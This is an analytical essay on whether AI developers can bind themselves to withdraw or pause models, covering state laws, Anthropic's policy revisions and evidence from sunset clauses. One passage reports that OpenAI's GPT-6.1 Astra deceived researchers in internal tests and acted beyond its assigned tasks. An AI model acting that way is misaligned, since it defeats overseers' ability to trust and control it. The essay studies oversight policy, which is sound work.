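Laws in California and New York require the largest AI developers to keep promises they wrote themselves. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act will impose much the same duty from January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. The two laws use the same revenue and computing thresholds.

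A framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds and its response to serious safety incidents, but not when the developer would withdraw a deployed model. If a developer does include a withdrawal criterion, though, ignoring it would break state law. The two statutes therefore let developers bind themselves, because each adds an outside enforcer to what used to be a voluntary policy.

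The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A product with $500 million in annual sales makes about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine for one violation would be less than a day's sales. But prosecutors might count several violations, and a public finding of breach could hurt the company more than the fine.

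A developer also has less to lose by rewriting its framework than by breaching it. Both laws allow this as long as the developer publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days, and neither requires anyone to approve the change. A developer that saw a withdrawal criterion about to be met could delete it and explain why. The explanation would at least be public, so employees, customers and reporters could judge it. Anthropic, for example, has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times.

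### Planning a shutdown before it is needed

Most of these devices make it harder to keep a system in use, but planning ahead can also make it easier to withdraw one. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is an early proposal of this kind for AI. It urges developers who serve models through an interface they control to prepare ways of restricting a model after release, such as blocking particular users, limiting how often people use it, removing features, forbidding certain uses, or shutting it down.

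Developers would set thresholds for these steps by working out how specific disasters might happen. In one example, the trigger is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available only to approved safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to an older model until it has solved the problem. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automating the response where the threshold is clear and people would react too slowly, and keeping manual triggers for dangers that nobody foresaw. They also cite Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to pause it, as an example of how to share the authority to stop.

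The proposal doesn't assume that companies will want to do this. Customers may leave for a competitor after a shutdown, and a cautious company may fall behind a careless one. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days, before many other products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to pull models built into many products, which fits the rising cost of withdrawal in the model above.

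Their main remedy is a fallback plan, in which the developer and its customers agree in advance on what the customers will use if the model becomes unavailable. This might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The contract would require such a plan and protect the developer when it restricts access.

In the hypothetical case, a fallback that does half of the system's work would cut the lost value from $1.8 million to $0.9 million. If rehearsals also cut the switching cost from $1.2 million to $0.4 million, withdrawal would cost $1.3 million. That is less than the $1.5 million expected cost of breach when enforcement is 30% likely, so the operator would withdraw even though it would probably face no enforcement if it kept the system running. A $0.2 million waiver would still be cheaper, and these figures exclude the cost of keeping the fallback ready. Some industries similarly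 build up decommissioning funds in advance, which reduce what an operator has to pay when dismantling begins.

A fallback can stop working while the plan for it stays on file, because staff forget the manual procedure or the vendor retires the older model. Only regular tests can show that it still works. O'Brien and colleagues add that for some decisions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, limiting the role of AI in the first place may be safer than relying on a fallback.

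O'Brien and colleagues suggested that governments could require incident procedures and back them with penalties, and California and New York have since passed laws that do so. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and, once the RAISE Act takes effect, within 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires a shutdown threshold, a tested fallback or a contract clause that lets the developer restrict access.

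### Whoever makes a rule can usually unmake it

The main objection to self-binding is that whoever can make a rule can usually undo it. Ulysses couldn't take back his orders because his crew couldn't hear him, but a chief executive can reverse an earlier decision, and a legislature can repeal its own laws. Elster came to share part of this worry in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he backed away from comparing a constitution to a person's self-binding, partly because people who write constitutions often want to bind somebody else.

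The EU's high-risk rules show how a deadline can be postponed. They were due to apply to the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The amending regulation therefore delayed the date by 16 months. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. That deadline was a start date for legal duties rather than a withdrawal criterion, and the reasons for moving it were reasonable. But some of the bodies that weren't ready were public ones whose work was supposed to make the date achievable. A withdrawal date would be just as vulnerable to delay if it depended on a regulator first publishing a test or appointing an inspector.

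New York weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect. The version that the state senate passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). The amended act contains no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. State AI laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

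Supporters of binding rules can answer that whoever writes a rule can make it harder to undo. A manager can cancel an internal policy in an afternoon, but moving the EU's dates took votes in both the European Parliament and the Council, which no single company could have arranged. That deadline applied to a whole industry, however, so many companies had the same reason to want more time. A condition trigger that applies to one failing system doesn't give other companies that shared reason, so a law that an industry can get changed may still hold against a single operator. Date triggers could get some of the same protection if each license expired on its own anniversary.

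## The view that criteria should stay open to revision

Some people see the ability to revise criteria as a strength. People usually write criteria before the system has been used, so they may choose the wrong measure or threshold. If nurses at the hypothetical hospital catch most of the cases its alert misses, the 70% rule could deprive them of a useful tool because of an early guess.

The fullest AI example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risks from its AI models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Most of the rules concern training and releasing new models, not withdrawing old ones. But the policy raises the same question as a withdrawal criterion, because Anthropic set conditions in advance that could later put it at a serious disadvantage. The company has revised the policy eight times since 2023.

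### From a promise to pause to a list of goals

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic made conditional commitments. If a model reached a given level of capability, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2, for the models it already had, and ASL-3, mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. If its models became too capable for its existing safeguards, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards were sufficient.

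*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes a narrow exception in the first version of the policy. It was a footnote about an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

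Version 2 also contained something close to a true withdrawal criterion. If a released model turned out to need stronger safeguards, and Anthropic could not provide them or an adequate stopgap, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. Anthropic has never publicly invoked this rule.

In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it put them in place. The main ones were classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Because the safeguards were ready, it could release the model without a pause. Earlier that month, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders.

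Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promised to keep its ASL-3 protections but moved several harder requirements into its recommendations for the industry. In place of the pause, it publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. If it goes ahead with a model partly because rivals already pose similar risks, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

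The new version also raised the threshold for AI that can do AI research. Under the old rules, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't reached this threshold, but added that it was getting harder to be sure. Two weeks later, Anthropic changed the threshold to a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one, and it no longer promises to write the case.

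Judging by Anthropic's (2026) revision log, later versions have not reversed any of this. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could pause whenever it thought fit, which was already true. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, of July 8, as the latest.

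### The reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic's thresholds proved hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement of version 3.0 that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

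This is the best supported of the company's reasons, and it resembles the difficulty of defining sepsis, but it doesn't settle whether to drop the pause. A rule can specify what happens when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic treated such doubt as a reason to act in May 2025, and it could have written that default into the policy for the higher levels too. The company answers that its own uncertainty is a weak argument for asking other developers or governments to act, and persuading them was one purpose of the thresholds.

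Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and less careful developers might take the lead. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this remark in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long criticism of the change.

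Few people expected rivals to stop. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, but publishing a framework is much easier than pausing. Still, the escape clause in version 2 already addressed this problem, so Anthropic could have kept its commitment and used the clause if a rival's actions made it necessary.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic gained by not doing so, because version 3.0 lets it cross a threshold first. Under the old clause, it could loosen its safeguards once another developer had reached the threshold or was about to, on the grounds that its own models would then add little risk. The change matters most to a company in the lead, as Mowshowitz thought Anthropic arguably was.

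Williams and Freund prefer openly changing the criteria to relying on an escape clause. A company that relies on such a clause has to argue that its own actions add little to the danger, and it will be tempted to argue this even when the claim is false. They think an honest statement that Anthropic might go ahead was worth more than a promise it was unlikely to keep.

Another reason was that one company can't meet the highest requirements alone. The old policy implied that Anthropic would eventually have to protect its models from theft by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which calls the relevant standard, Security Level 5, "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

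The citation supports less than it seems to. According to Williams and Freund, the old ASL-4 security standard corresponded to RAND's Security Level 4, one step lower, and version 3.0 made that standard a recommendation too. Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments. He thought the company could achieve this kind of protection in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by doing something nearly as costly.

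But a rule that forbids release without certain safeguards is meant for cases where those safeguards aren't available. If a hospital can't get its alert above 70%, that is a reason to apply the rule. The higher levels are hard to reach, so a pause would have been long and expensive. Whether it would also have been a mistake depends on the argument about rivals.

Karnofsky also argued that expensive triggers discourage honesty. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would halt the company, the people who make that judgment have a strong motive not to declare it. Suppose a new model would earn $50 million a week and a pause would last 20 weeks. Declaring the threshold crossed would then cost $1 billion, while commissioning another study might cost $5 million and would postpone the decision. Another study will look sensible every time, especially when no test can settle the question.

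Karnofsky concluded that a company will describe its risks more candidly if the description has no automatic consequence. This should worry anyone who writes a condition trigger, because a hospital's quality office could face the same pressure to be less candid. However, this is mainly a problem when the operator judges itself, since an outside evaluator wouldn't lose the $1 billion.

Version 3.0 requires independent review of a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. By November 2026 the company had gone further and given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Evaluators like these could have supplied the independent judgment that the original pause commitment lacked,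 but Anthropic had already dropped the pause that their judgment might have triggered.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz accepts much of Anthropic's reasoning. He thinks that if the company was never going to pause, it did well to admit this before a pause was required. But he also thinks it broke promises that people had relied on, and made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's commitments in future.

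Much of his evidence is what employees used to say. When a critic on the forum LessWrong complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to a mast.

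Anthropic's policy did not meet Elster's test for self-binding. The company kept the power to revise the policy, and nothing outside the company made revision harder except the anger it would face for going back on its word. Mowshowitz reads Karnofsky as treating that anger as another reason to avoid firm commitments, and objects that it was the policy's only enforcement mechanism.

Anthropic's staff disagree about how much the company had promised. Kaplan denied the company had made a U-turn. Hubinger said the LessWrong comment had described where the lines were and hadn't promised they would never move. Karnofsky had always expected the policy to change drastically, and said people had offered few specific examples of important plans that depended on the old version. But Drake Thomas, an employee who prefers version 3.0, conceded that the early policy and many staff statements had presented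 a "much more ironclad" commitment than the company now held to, and that this deserved criticism.

Williams and Freund were dismayed at first, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic discloses more than other developers do, including about models it uses only internally. They remain worried that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work and that other companies will weaken their policies without disclosing more in return. They admit that losing the commitment troubled them less than it troubled others, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

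Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, liked the new reporting but saw a danger in having no fixed threshold that forces somebody to decide. Risk can then rise a little with each model without ever causing alarm.

The disagreement is partly about the meaning of the word "promise", but a few facts can help show whether a company revised a criterion because it had learned something or because it wanted to avoid acting on it. One is how close the company was to triggering the criterion when it made the change. Anthropic's log makes this unusually easy to check.

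| Revision | What Anthropic changed | Where things stood |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0, October 2024 | Lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six | It had just missed the three-month interval by three days |
| Version 2.2, May 2025 | Reduced the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop | It activated ASL-3 later that month |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment and raised the AI research threshold | It had said two weeks earlier that ruling out the old research threshold was getting harder |

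The 2024 change is the clearest case of loosening a requirement after missing it, and also the least serious. Anthropic itself disclosed the delay and explained that the extra days had produced better tests. A longer interval may well be the better rule. But the company that missed the deadline also decided to double the interval, and an operator with a worse reason could do the same.

Some revisions tightened the policy rather than loosening it. Version 2.1, for example, added a threshold for models that could substantially help state programs develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An operator that only relaxes its criteria deserves more suspicion than one that also tightens them.

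Version 3.0 came soon after the statement about Claude Opus 4.6, which looks bad, but Thomas's account makes a hasty reaction less likely, since staff were already discussing something like version 3.0 in January 2025. But the account also means that for about a year, outsiders were reading a commitment that people inside the company were considering abandoning. A company that wants credit for revising its rules openly should probably announce that a rule is under review, as well as the result.

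It also helps to know whether the operator had learned anything new, as the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood example had not. Anthropic learned that its thresholds were hard to measure. It learned less about the difficulty of acting alone because, by its own account, it recognized from the start that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. It had hoped that governments would have stepped in by then. Their failure to do so was new information to some extent, but critics had predicted for years that competition would weaken the commitment.

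It also matters what the operator replaces the old rule with. If the hospital changes how it counts sepsis cases, it still has to switch off an alert that fails the new count. The change in Version 3.0 is more like the hospital replacing its duty to switch off an alert with a catch rate below 70% with a promise to publish the rate every six months.

Publication can still change behavior. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, almost three months ahead of its Roadmap target. Karnofsky thinks ambitious but achievable goals like this one do more for safety than requirements nobody knows how to meet. He may be right, but such goals don't specify when the company should stop.

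Anthropic therefore rewrote the pause commitment without formally breaching it. A count of honored and broken criteria would omit this case because no pause was ever required, even though anyone who had relied on the commitment lost it. California's SB 53 might have added some legal weight, since it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but Anthropic complies with such laws through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

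Supporters of revision could answer much of the criticism with rules about how to revise. A developer could give several months' notice before it loosens a criterion, or apply the change only to models it hasn't started training. It could also give someone other than the operator a veto. Any of these rules would let the developer correct a bad threshold while making it harder to remove a good one just before it takes effect.

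### Restraint in 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, lists conditions for halting a planned deployment among the features that such policies share, but not the withdrawal of a model that people already use.

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held models back. If companies will stop when they see good reason to, fixed criteria may matter less than their supporters think, though that depends largely on why each company stopped.

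OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), summarizing Wall Street Journal reporting in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and had acted beyond the tasks they gave it. Reuters reported that month in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

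This is closer than Anthropic's decisions to applying an existing standard. But outsiders can't tell whether "the bar" was a number OpenAI wrote down before the tests or a judgment it reached after seeing the results. They also can't tell how many earlier models narrowly cleared it, or whether OpenAI had ever moved it. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model was a fresh judgment. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) begins "We recently decided". Anthropic had chosen a higher standard of alignment and security than it then met, and gave itself at least six weeks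 to reach it. No incident had prompted the decision. The company set the standard and applied it at about the same time, so it wasn't honoring a criterion set in advance.

Commenters on the announcement disagreed about how much the delay mattered. One wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would use the time for other work it needed to do anyway. Another pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

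The hold on general releases looks more like a condition trigger. Anthropic stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, and it will resume when they are. A missing safeguard therefore caused the stop, much as planned in the 2023 policy. However, Amodei described the standard as the one "we believe more capable models require", which sounds like a judgment the company made at the time. Anthropic also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei said in October that the company had held back an earlier model, Mythos, for four months.

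Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it voluntarily delayed both training and releases. This is good evidence for Karnofsky's claim that giving up the commitment didn't mean giving up restraint. Mowshowitz had written in April that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice to pause for an extended period. Six weeks may or may not be long enough to count. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against its own interests.

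That inconsistency is the main weakness of relying on judgment. Customers, rivals and regulators can't predict when a company will act on its judgment, and can't hold the company to account if it doesn't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes stopping or pausing AI development in general, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The statement is worded as a criterion, but Anthropic would decide whether the condition was met, and nobody would enforce it.

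Unlike OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, none of these decisions took a model away from people who were using it. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month. Anthropic's hold also applied to new models, so its customers could keep using the ones they had.

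## Does the program stop unless someone acts? Evidence from sunset clauses

A sunset clause is the closest public precedent for a date trigger that stops a system unless somebody acts. US states have attached these clauses to their agencies for 50 years. Hundreds of the dates have arrived, and most of the agencies survived. People who hold the fourth view value the review that a criterion forces, so they think the number of closures is the wrong measure.

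### How a sunset review works

Some sunset clauses only put an end date in a single law. State sunset laws for agencies also schedule a review before that date. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976. According to Daniels (1994), in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, the law was meant more to make legislators evaluate agencies thoroughly than to close them immediately. By 1981, 36 states had adopted a sunset law, most of them following a model from Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group.

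Texas adopted its sunset law in 1977, and Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) uses it as the standard example. An agency under review first evaluates itself. Staff of the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission then separately assess how well the agency performs, what it costs and whether the state needs it. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds hearings and recommends changes. The legislature then considers a bill that would keep the agency, usually for another 12 years. If no bill passes, the agency has up to a year to wind up its affairs and then closes.

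This process has most of the parts of a good withdrawal criterion. The trigger is a date, outsiders do the measuring, the agency doesn't decide whether it continues, and the agency ends if no one acts.

Besides closing an agency or leaving it alone, legislators can renew it with changes or merge it with another body, which Baugus and Bose (2015) list as separate outcomes in *Sunset Legislation in the States*. Maryland once had a board that licensed electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current. After a 2002 review found too few electrologists to justify a separate board, the state replaced it with an electrology committee under the Board of Nursing and still required electrologists to have a license.

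### How often the agency closes

Baugus and Bose collected review results from 11 states, mostly for the years 2005 to 2014. The states eliminated 104 boards or laws in 505 reviews (21%). But Ohio accounted for 274 of the reviews and 79 of the eliminations, because it reviews a large number of small boards and ad hoc committees. The other ten states eliminated 25 out of 231 (about 11%). Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware eliminated none.

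The lower figure is probably the better guide for an AI system that people still use. Nobody defends a committee that no longer meets, so closing one is more like deleting a model that nobody has used for a year.

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. After these reviews, the state abolished 42 agencies and programs outright and another 54 whose functions it moved or merged. Dividing by 603 gives 7% for the first group and 16% for both together, but neither figure is an exact closure rate.

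One problem is that the total counts reviews, and most agencies have had several. Suppose a state reviews the same 100 agencies in each of four rounds and closes 10 of them in the last. It has closed 10% of its agencies, but the total is 10 closures in 400 reviews, or 2.5%.

The total also includes bodies that the process can't close. Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) covers 12 entities, of which only three were subject to abolition: the prison department, the information technology department and the Texas Lottery Commission. The legislature renewed the first two and abolished the Lottery Commission, so the closure rate was one in 12 of the entities reviewed, or one in three of those that could be abolished. Another department took over the lottery, so Texas didn't stop any of the activities under review.

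Even 16% is not clearly higher than the termination rate without sunset reviews. Lewis's rate for US federal agencies, about 3.8% a year, would add up to roughly 37% over 12 years, although his terminations include many reorganizations.

Closures also seem to have slowed after the first few years. Daniels reports that states had terminated 271 entities within six years of Colorado's law and 325 by January 1989, which is only 54 more in the slightly longer period that followed. The comparison is rough because the two totals come from different surveys and some states had stopped holding reviews by 1989. Still, one would expect a slowdown if the first round removed the agencies that nobody wanted and left the ones with defenders.

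By 1990, twelve of the 36 states that had passed sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. In most of the twelve, part-time legislators with few professional staff struggled to do the evaluations. The states that quit also complained about cost, lobbying by interest groups, and how few agencies had closed. Florida kept its law until 2011. By 1990 it had ended 90 agencies under the law but had created 104 new ones.

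### The case for forced review

An agency that must justify itself in three years has a reason to fix its worst problems now, so by the time of the review there may be few grounds for closing it. A low closure rate is therefore to be expected whether the threat of closure is effective or empty. The review also makes someone collect information that nobody previously had a reason to collect. And because the agency will close unless the legislature passes a renewal bill, that bill is hard to block, and reformers can attach changes to it.

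The economists Russell Sobel and John Dove made a similar argument about regulations in a study quoted by the Idaho Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group. They concluded that sunset provisions "force a re-evaluation of all regulations" and tend to reduce how much a state regulates. Sunset provisions were the only factor that mattered in every one of their statistical models.

Baugus and Bose's sample of 15 sunset reports, which they call nonscientific, also suggests that reform is more common than closure. In seven cases the state renewed the board or law with significant changes or recommendations, in five it renewed without them, in two it abolished the body, and in one it put off the decision.

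A scheduled review can lead to reform. A review in 2018 and 2019 of Texas's alcohol laws, which had barely changed since 1935, led the state to cut the number of license and permit types from 75 to 36 and to let small brewpubs sell malt beverages to go. Without a scheduled review, legislators might have left the old system alone for another decade. But Texas had been holding sunset reviews for 40 years by then, so a forced review doesn't always produce reform.

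The Texas legislature has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations to it since 2001, which is the best overall evidence from the state. In 2025 it enacted 76% overall, 78% of the proposed changes to statutes, and 57% of the funding proposals. Most government commission reports have much less influence.

However, 10 of the 12 commissioners are legislators, who know what their colleagues will accept and can leave out anything that won't pass. The percentage also counts a trivial change to an advisory committee the same as the overhaul of an agency. It shows that the reviews are followed by new law, but not that the new law is an improvement or that the legislature wouldn't have passed it anyway.

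Estimates of the money saved have a similar weakness. The commission credits its reviews with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar it has cost. Baugus and Bose cite a Nevada study that found an even higher return for Texas, 27 to 1, up to 2009. They also cite Jonathan Waller's dissertation, which found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. Baugus and Bose suggest that wasteful states may have been more likely to adopt the laws and have since caught up with the others. A simpler explanation is that $1.1 billion over 40 years is too small to notice in the budget of a state that spends well over $100 billion a year.

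The 2025 session in Texas also offers a small piece of evidence that a review can lead to reform without the threat of closure. The legislature passed six of the eight sunset bills, and four of those six were about river authorities that were not subject to abolition.

The two bills that failed show how the threat of closure pushes legislators to act. The Texas Ethics Commission can't be closed through the sunset process, so when its bill failed, it carried on under the old law and the legislature didn't have to do anything. Its next review is in 12 years. The Lottery Commission did face closure, so when its bill failed, the legislature had to decide who would run the lottery. It passed a different bill, which moved the lottery to another agency, banned courier services that sell tickets, capped how many tickets a customer can buy at once, and required another review within a few years. The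 threat of closure wasn't the only cause, because the commission's missteps had already given legislators reasons to act.

Australia's annual review of high-risk AI uses has the same default as the Ethics Commission's.

### Do sunset laws make states richer?

In *An Iridescent Sunset* (2026; first published as a journal article in 2025), Quandt and Jones make a much larger claim for sunset laws. Using about 60 years of data, they estimate that the laws raise a state's economic output per person by 59.8%, or $14,000 in 2022 dollars.

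The researchers compared growth in states that adopted a sunset law with growth over the same years in states that didn't. Suppose output per person rose from $30,000 to $36,000 in the adopting states and from $30,000 to $34,000 in the others. The researchers would attribute the extra $2,000 to the law. This is valid only if, after they adjust for differences they can measure, both groups would have grown by the same amount without the law.

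Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, gives a smaller effect of 27%, or about $9,000, within ten years of adoption, with the gains tapering off after about five years. When the researchers dropped states that had no good match, the average effect became "meaningfully smaller", and for some groups of adopting states the estimates were negative. A few states therefore account for the largest figures.

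Even the smaller estimate is hard to believe. The Texas commission's $1.1 billion in savings over 40 years comes to about $35 per Texan, or less than $1 a year. Lighter regulation could also help the economy in ways that don't appear in the state budget, but those gains would have to be enormous to reach $9,000 a year.

Differences between the states that adopted sunset laws and those that didn't may explain part of the result. Nearly all the early laws date from 1976 to 1981. According to Daniels's list, Texas, Florida, Georgia and Arizona adopted one, but Michigan, Ohio, New York and Wisconsin did not. At the time, many southern and western states were growing quickly for other reasons, while the old industrial states were losing factories. Unless a comparison fully adjusts for this, some of that shift will look like an effect of sunset laws, which would also explain why the effect shrinks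 when the states are better matched.

Quandt and Jones used a different method for four states in which the regulations themselves expire. For each state, they built a weighted mix of other states that matched its economic path before the law, then checked whether the two diverged afterward. Only Tennessee showed a robust result, a gain of about $3,000 per person. Cicero Institute's *New Research* attributes this to Tennessee's strict design, under which new rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. That may be right, but with a robust result in only one of four states, something else that happened in Tennessee could also explain the gain.

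Quandt is the chief economist of the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for such laws and argued for them in *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024). That affiliation doesn't make the findings wrong, but Quandt and Jones acknowledge that earlier studies found no improvement in efficiency.

The timing they report is more plausible than the size of the gains. They think early reviews clear out a backlog of low-value agencies and rules and the gains then stop, which fits the drop in closures after 1982. An organization that reviews its AI systems for the first time should probably expect the same pattern. It will find several that nobody uses, and switching those off will reveal little about whether it would switch off a popular one.

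### When Congress lets a date pass

When the US Congress sets end dates, it usually puts them in individual laws, and no commission reviews the law before it expires. Some of these dates have made a difference. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many newly made semiautomatic rifles and large ammunition magazines for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension to another gun bill, but then rejected the whole bill. The ban ended that September, even though a majority of senators had voted to extend it. Without the end date, it would have stayed in force by default.

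The ban lapsed completely because a ban needs only legal force. Once prosecutors could no longer bring charges for new sales, nothing was left to shut down. Most programs, and all AI systems, have staff, contracts and equipment that can keep working after their legal authority ends.

Three surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020, including one that let investigators obtain business records in national security cases. The House and Senate each passed a renewal that year but never agreed on a common version. Investigators could still use the powers in investigations that had begun before the deadline. A similar lapse in 2015 lasted only days before Congress restored most of the powers in modified form.

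Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act shows how large a program can continue after its end date. The law lets US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025. According to a government figure reported by Michigan Public (2026), over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on what the program collects.

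Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension* reports that Congress postponed the date by ten days while Republicans argued among themselves about reforms. Congress then added another six weeks, with the House voting 261 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). A third extension failed, and the law lapsed at the end of June 12.

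Democrats had turned against renewing Section 702 after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Nobody had decided that the program didn't work, but its end date gave them leverage in a separate dispute. Texas had the same problem in 2017, when a bill to renew the board that licenses doctors stalled in a fight over other legislation. The legislature went home without renewing the board, and the governor had to call a special session to save it.

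The surveillance didn't stop on June 12 either. A special court approves the program for a year at a time and had reportedly done so in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in effect remain valid until they expire. Companies still have to hand over data, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. Two senior senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

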